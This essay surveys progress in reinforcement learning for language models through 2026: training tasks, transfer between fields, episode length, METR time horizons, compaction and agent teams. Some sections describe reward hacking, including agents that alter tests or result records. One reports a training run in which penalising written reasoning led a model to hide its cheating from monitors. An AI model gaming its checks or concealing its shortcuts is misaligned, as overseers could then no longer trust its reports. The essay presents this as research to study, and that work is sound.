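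Training sets of this kind continued to grow in 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning for a programming agent across roughly 120,000 environments. Xiaomi used both real and generated tasks, which covered debugging, command-line work, web development and general tool use. The two companies count differently, so their totals don't give a rate of growth. But by 2026 a developer could train a model on far more kinds of problem than the nine named categories of request in InstructGPT's data, and these problems required many actions rather than the single reply InstructGPT had to give.

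Cotra had expected leading systems to learn a great deal from their work for customers, but V3.2 learned to act as an agent mainly from tasks that DeepSeek collected or constructed for training. At least one company did also learn from real use, since OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from users in 2025, but those ratings were feedback on conversations.

### Does practice in one field help in another?

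If skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks, a company can train a model on tasks whose results are easy to check and hope it improves at the rest of a scientist's job. Otherwise, the company would need training tasks for every part of that job.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, by Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues, was the largest study of this question in 2025. They released Guru, a collection of about 92,000 checkable problems in six fields, and compared how models improved when trained on problems from the same field or from others. Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other fields, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they trained on those kinds of problems. Two models trained on all six fields,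 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% on a set of 17 tests.

The researchers suggested that pretraining explains the difference. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, so training in other areas may bring out skills the model already has. The other three are rarer, so the model has to learn more of them from scratch. If that is right, skills will carry over least to work that people seldom write down, such as much of the thinking behind a biology paper. Such work may need its own training tasks, and it is also among the hardest for a program to check.

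DeepSeek tested whether training on its constructed tasks improved a model's performance on other tasks. It took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks, without long reasoning, to isolate their effect. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, one of which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. A comparison model whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and programming did not improve on these tests.

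This supports Cotra's claim that variety matters. Training on tens of thousands of search and programming tasks didn't help with customer service, while training on a few thousand more varied tasks did. However, the outside tests closely resembled the constructed tasks, since both involve calling unfamiliar tools to meet a list of conditions. Improvement at tasks like booking flights may not carry over to very different tasks, such as designing an experiment.

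Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, in contrast, describes gains in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning from its programming-agent training. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the companies used different models and tests, and Xiaomi's environments may have been more varied than DeepSeek's programming tasks. But they make it hard to say in general that practice in programming carries over to other work. Whether it does seems to depend on what else the model has learned and on which other work the researchers measure.

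The pattern was similar in ordinary conversation. When people compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1 for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. R1's second stage had shown the same split between problem-solving and everyday requests. Most of the evidence therefore supports transfer between related skills. There is much weaker evidence that practising on checkable problems also makes a model better at work that only people can judge.

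### When the check is the weak point

Flattery and time pressure don't affect automatic checks, but these checks measure only part of what their designers want. Wang and colleagues criticize checks on final answers for ignoring how the model reached those answers.

Suppose the eight answers in the earlier example were to a multiple-choice question with four options. A model that guessed at random would get two right on average, and training would reinforce the reasoning in those two even if it was nonsense. Over thousands of questions, the effect of pure luck evens out because no way of guessing is right more often than another, but training keeps reinforcing a poor method that beats chance. If the longest option is correct 35% of the time, a model that can't solve the question will get more reward by choosing it, and may learn to write a plausible justification afterwards.

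Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels, which the calendar bug can illustrate:

- **Surface features.** The assistant learns that longer or more confident explanations of its repair get better marks.
- **Shortcuts in the work itself.** It writes a repair that handles only the year in the test.
- **Weaknesses in the judge.** It learns what a particular AI judge overlooks and produces repairs with those faults.
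- **The surroundings.** It changes the test or the record of the result and leaves the bug alone.

The wider range of tasks has brought new ways to cheat along with new skills. A model cannot alter an exam it is answering, but an agent that repairs software often has access to the tests, because programmers need that access too. Developers can make rules against the kinds of cheating they think of. DeepSeek, for example, required solutions to its general tasks to use the tools rather than read the database directly, and it counted a software repair only if the working parts of the program stayed intact.

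Wang and colleagues also cite recent evidence that reward hacking carries over from one task to another. A model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can learn to distinguish satisfying the evaluator from doing the task, and then look for ways to satisfy the evaluator on other tasks. This is close to what Cotra feared from varied training. The survey's explanation is still a hypothesis, and researchers who deliberately train models on shortcuts may see more carryover than a company that removes the shortcuts it finds.

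By late 2026, Christiano was much more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A capable model has many more ways to look successful than the simulated claw of 2017 had, and developers have to notice each one before they can fix it.

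### A penalty on written reasoning

This behaviour is easier to catch in models like o1, which often write down what they are about to do. The obvious response is to penalise a model when its reasoning mentions that it will take a shortcut, but when Google did this by accident, the results were not encouraging.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had been hitting the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that played no part in any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

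| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases about cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

As a rough estimate of the combined effect, if the features in the second row rise in proportion to the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there would be 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who looked only for words about cheating would have concluded that the model was improving, even though unmentioned cheating had become about four times as common.

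The model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, which meant giving up the reward that cheating earned, or by no longer writing about the cheating, which meant giving up nothing. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. This comparison rests on very few runs, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

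Google's accident shows how rewarding honest-looking thoughts can go wrong, although written reasoning is not the same as the internal computation that Cotra's baseline left unrewarded. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI had adopted a similar rule for o1 in 2024. It hoped to read the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it decided not to train that reasoning to follow company policy or please users. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly because, without that training, it might contain things OpenAI didn't want to show them.

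Leaving the reasoning alone prevents direct pressure from making it worse evidence, but a model may still be able to control what it writes there. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, according to a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model.

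## 2024 to 2026: longer training episodes

In Cotra's story, Alex might work on a research problem for 12 days before receiving its only reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on far shorter attempts, cutting off each answer at about 33,000 tokens for most of the training and about 66,000 for the last fifth. A model generating 50 tokens a second would reach the higher limit in about 22 minutes.

By November 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. It is hard to tell whether this required much longer training episodes, partly because people use similar terms for several different lengths.

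### One bug, three lengths

Suppose an AI agent takes 20 minutes to fix a bug that would take an experienced programmer four hours. The agent writes 60,000 tokens while fixing it and gets its reward when the tests pass.

| Length | What it measures | For this bug |
|---|---|---|
| Training episode | One complete attempt, up to the last reward | 20 minutes, or 60,000 tokens |
| Task time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | The task counts as four hours |
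| Effective horizon length | How much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped | Perhaps seconds, if the change makes the agent mistype commands |

A model could train only on 20-minute episodes and still have a task time horizon of a week. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

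### How METR measures task length

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It calculates a time horizon like this:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours.
2. It gives an AI agent six separate attempts at each task and checks the results for reward hacking.
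3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at eight hours and k at 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours.

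These figures are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too conservative. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

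In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results that include much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new results are estimates, because timing someone on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive.

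Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal proportional increases in the horizon aren't equally hard. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

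METR's older tasks are almost all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might take much less time.

Work inside AI companies is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their models could complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's results for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long. However, those extrapolations relied on a general index of AI ability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. In March, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) had estimated that the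 gap between METR's tasks and typical company tasks was only two or three times, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

### A single result for 1.44 million tokens

Now suppose a company wants to train a model on tasks that take the model itself eight hours. At 50 tokens a second, one attempt contains

8 × 3,600 × 50 = 1,440,000 tokens

and at the end a program reports that the attempt passed or failed. If the model passes one time in 100, the company generates 144 million tokens for each success.

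Longer episodes also slow down training. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, which would take nine and a half years if the attempts in each step took eight hours. A company can run many attempts at once and update the model before the slowest ones finish, but it still has to wait hours to see how an update affected the results.

Then the company has to work out which of the 1.44 million tokens contributed to the success. Suppose that writing a plan before starting raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. To detect a difference that small, the company needs about 20,000 attempts with a plan and 20,000 without, or about 58 billion tokens in total. If the plan raised the chance from 20% to 80%, a few dozen attempts would be enough. Most good working habits are probably closer to the first case, since each one helps a little.

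In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide. In pretraining, every token tests the model's prediction, which Ord estimated gives about three bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit for the whole attempt, and only about 0.08 bits if the model passes one time in 100. Ord took 10,000 tokens as the rough length of an episode when o1 was new. An eight-hour attempt is 144 times as long and still gives at most one bit.

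One reply to Ord was that a model can learn more from the single bit than this suggests. An attempt may contain 100 small decisions, and training adjusts the model's tendency to make each of them. Each adjustment is tiny and often wrong, but the errors average out over many attempts in different situations, which may leave the model with a habit that works generally. In the planning example, the same 40,000 attempts could also show whether it helped to run the tests early or to read the documentation first, as long as the model varied those choices independently.

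R1-Zero supports this reply. It made large gains on the AIME from 5.3 million answers, which provided at most about 5.3 million bits of information about correctness, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Counting bits shows that reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach facts. The number of bits is a much worse guide to the value of what the model learns, especially if pretraining has already supplied the skills and the model mainly has to learn when to use them.

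Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. He found that letting a model do 100 times as much reasoning per answer brought the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies had managed such large increases in reinforcement learning because they started from very little, but he expected further increases to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

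METR's trend hadn't slowed a year later. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ord, but it isn't conclusive, because better pretraining and software around the model also lengthen the horizon. Models were also doing much more work per task, as Ord predicted.

### Ways to make episodes longer

The simplest way to lengthen a training episode is to let the model write more before the episode ends. DeepSeek reported a clear jump in R1-Zero's accuracy when it doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so longer episodes can help even with exam questions. But a model can only process a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and an attempt of 1.44 million tokens would fill a 200,000-token window more than seven times.

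OpenAI's method is *compaction*. When the model has nearly filled its context window, it condenses the work so far, keeping the most important parts, and continues in a fresh window. It can repeat this until the task is finished. An eight-hour attempt with a 200,000-token window would need at least seven compactions.

Developers had already offered tools that summarised earlier work, but OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the first OpenAI model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through such summarising, called compaction. If the reward comes after several compactions, training can favour summaries that preserve what the model will need later. Compaction requires little more than the model's ability to write notes, whereas Alex had a separate database for its memories.

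In OpenAI's internal evaluations, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked for more than 24 hours on some tasks, testing its code and fixing failures as it went. At 50 tokens a second, that would be over four million tokens. This is evidence of how long the model can work in use, but its training episodes may have been shorter. A model that learned to write good summaries across two or three context windows might keep doing so across 20. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and operating a computer among the kinds of work in the training, but we can't tell from that list how long the episodes were.

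The model also scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI let it think for longer in that comparison, so compaction may explain little of the gain.

Intermediate rewards address the credit problem directly. OpenAI Five received small rewards for gathering resources, long before it won or lost. The equivalent for reasoning is to score each step. DeepSeek tried this for R1 and gave it up. Steps were hard to define, and judging whether each one was right took a lot of human work. When a model did the judging, the model in training learned to exploit it. Magma would face the same difficulties in rewarding Alex's hypotheses.

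The remaining method is to divide the work among agents, so that none of them needs a very long episode. A lead agent might assign one agent to each part of a program and read only their reports. The Chinese company Moonshot described how it trained Kimi K2.5 to do this when it released the model in January 2026. Reinforcement learning changed only the lead agent, not the agents it directed. Early in training, Moonshot gave the lead agent extra reward for delegating, because the agent otherwise tended to do everything itself.

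Much of the progress with teams of agents came from ordinary software built around already trained models. Redwood Research wrote such a program in early 2026 and thought models could become considerably better at working inside one, for instance by learning to write clearer instructions for each other. It also noted that companies generally can't give a model as many resources in each training attempt as customers will later, so some of the skill has to carry over from smaller tasks. Redwood thought getting it to carry over might not be very hard.

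### Months of programming with cheap checks

Redwood used its program to try two software projects, each of which it estimated would take people three to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of human guidance, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each project. On one project, their software matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poorly written. The agents also tended to stop too early, and Redwood had to remind them what mattered most.

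Based on this and similar evidence, such as a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely alone, Redwood estimated that the 50% horizon for such work in March 2026 was between a month and several years. That was around 20 times METR's figure for its own tasks, whereas Redwood had expected about four times. The estimate applies only to software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

Companies can use checks that are easy to run as rewards in training, and an agent can use them while it works. It writes a set of tests, tries something, sees what fails and tries again. If an agent has a 5% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins the project, it has a 13% chance of getting through a 40-hour week without one, and its 50% horizon is about 13.5 hours. If tests let it catch and repair nine of every ten such mistakes, the risk falls to 0.5% an hour, its chance of getting through the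 week rises to 82%, and its 50% horizon rises to 138 hours.

The model's ability to write code is the same in both cases. In the second, its 90% horizon would still be only 21 hours, which fits Redwood's view that reliable performance is limited to much shorter tasks.

One can reasonably object to calling these projects long. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately. Copying an existing program might be similar. Adding 2,000 missing features at an hour each would take one person about a year, but perhaps no part of the work would depend on a decision made months earlier.

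Redwood partly agrees. It says that a lot of software work consists of many separate tasks, and that agents find it much harder to build systems this way when the parts interact closely. But the features of a compiler also interact, and repairing one can break another. The poor quality of the code suggests that the agents were weakest at planning its structure. They could satisfy each test, but they didn't plan as well as a good engineer who expected to maintain the code for years.

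The agents achieved much less when Redwood chose a task that needed ideas. They had to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily, and made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and weren't good at finding promising ideas or deciding which to pursue.

### Did training need long episodes?

In 2020, Cotra thought a transformative model might have to train on samples lasting months or years, but by August 2022 she expected training on short tasks to be enough to automate much of AI research. The Cambridge student expected long episodes and rare rewards to block progress without a major breakthrough.

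The student's view has held up worst, at least for software. In about a year, models went from completing METR tasks that take hours to ones that take a week, and some did months of work on Redwood's tasks. They used improved pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with compaction and agent teams. These two additions could count as breakthroughs, though compaction is a fairly modest one and leaves the recipe recognisable.

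Cotra's revised view looks much better. R1-Zero learned to correct its own mistakes from answers no longer than 66,000 tokens, and an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes can work for much longer than it did in training. Redwood's projects also resemble Cotra's toy example of walking left, in which most of the difficulty lies in movements that can be tested in a moment. A software project may last a year while the effective horizon for most of what the agent has to learn is a few minutes.

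Short episodes may not have been enough. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows, presumably because training within one window had not taught models everything they needed. The leading models of 2026 may have practised on tasks lasting many hours. But the public evidence rules out a need for episodes as long as a human would take to do the same task, since no company could have trained a model on thousands of consecutive attempts at a year-long project.

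Long training episodes may still matter for *taste*, the ability to make good decisions in unclear cases. Redwood found that taste was improving much more slowly than general agentic ability. It suspected that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well to other fields. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and a company can't shorten that wait by writing better tests.

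### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised a different problem. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. They were fairly good at tasks such as choosing clips, but they didn't improve as his human editors had. An editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about failures and picks up many small habits. A model could learn some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them by the next one.

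Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one. He thought summaries of earlier work would help mainly in programming, where most of the knowledge is already text. Even there, he had seen Claude Code undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

He gave even odds that AI would manage a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He argued that longer attempts would slow training, since a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

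Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that learning on the job was very useful but thought reinforcement learning could provide it. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same using comments from colleagues and its own assessment of the results. Greenblatt thought models were worse at this because they learned less from each experience and because their assessments of their own work became unreliable when training optimized for them. Both weaknesses were matters of degree and were improving. He expected AI to automate AI research fully before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

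A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance of such learning by the end of 2028. In that scenario, a company retrains its model every week, and later every day, partly on data from its work. Cotra had imagined something similar for Alex after deployment.

Models can now work on a project for much longer than when Patel wrote. Compaction carries information from one context window to the next, and training can improve what gets carried over. But compaction doesn't change the model's parameters, so when the project ends, the model has only the notes somebody saved for it. This is still closer to Patel's saxophone lesson than to six months of practice. Redwood also found that agents weren't very good at using advice in the middle of a project.

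METR's trend can't be used to answer Patel's objection, because METR compares models with people who are new to a task, and an experienced employee's advantage comes from knowing the work already. A better test is to give models a company's real work. The research group Epoch AI did this with six models, including the two that led its index of AI ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. That result fits Patel's objection, though a model can fall short of an employee for reasons other than a failure to learn.

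Even if Patel is right, the recipe may still produce transformative AI, since Cotra's August 2022 forecast didn't require the first models that speed up AI research to learn efficiently.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

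In 2022, Xander123 answered the Cambridge student by pointing to mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The proof strongly supports that reply. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude can't have copied a known solution. The objection that models trained this way could only make existing research a little more efficient no longer holds for mathematics.

It is less clear what the proof implies about long episodes. Lean reports an error as soon as a step fails, so Claude didn't have to finish the proof to find out that part of it was wrong. The number of lines is also a poor measure of how long the task was. A version from five days later had 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it was also correct.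 The finished proof also doesn't show how long Claude's training episodes were or how much pretraining contributed.

People still chose the problem, and Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). For HFDT to scale as far as Cotra assumes, a model would have to advance science without that guidance, and in fields that have nothing like Lean. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system at the level of a "research intern". It could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

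METR's November tests included a task much closer to that missing part. Models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So the recipe has scaled to original results of the highest importance in a field where results can be checked perfectly, and to months of work on software with good tests. There is less evidence for research that has neither kind of check, and it is less favourable. But Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had since reached "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard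 to predict how quickly models will improve at them.
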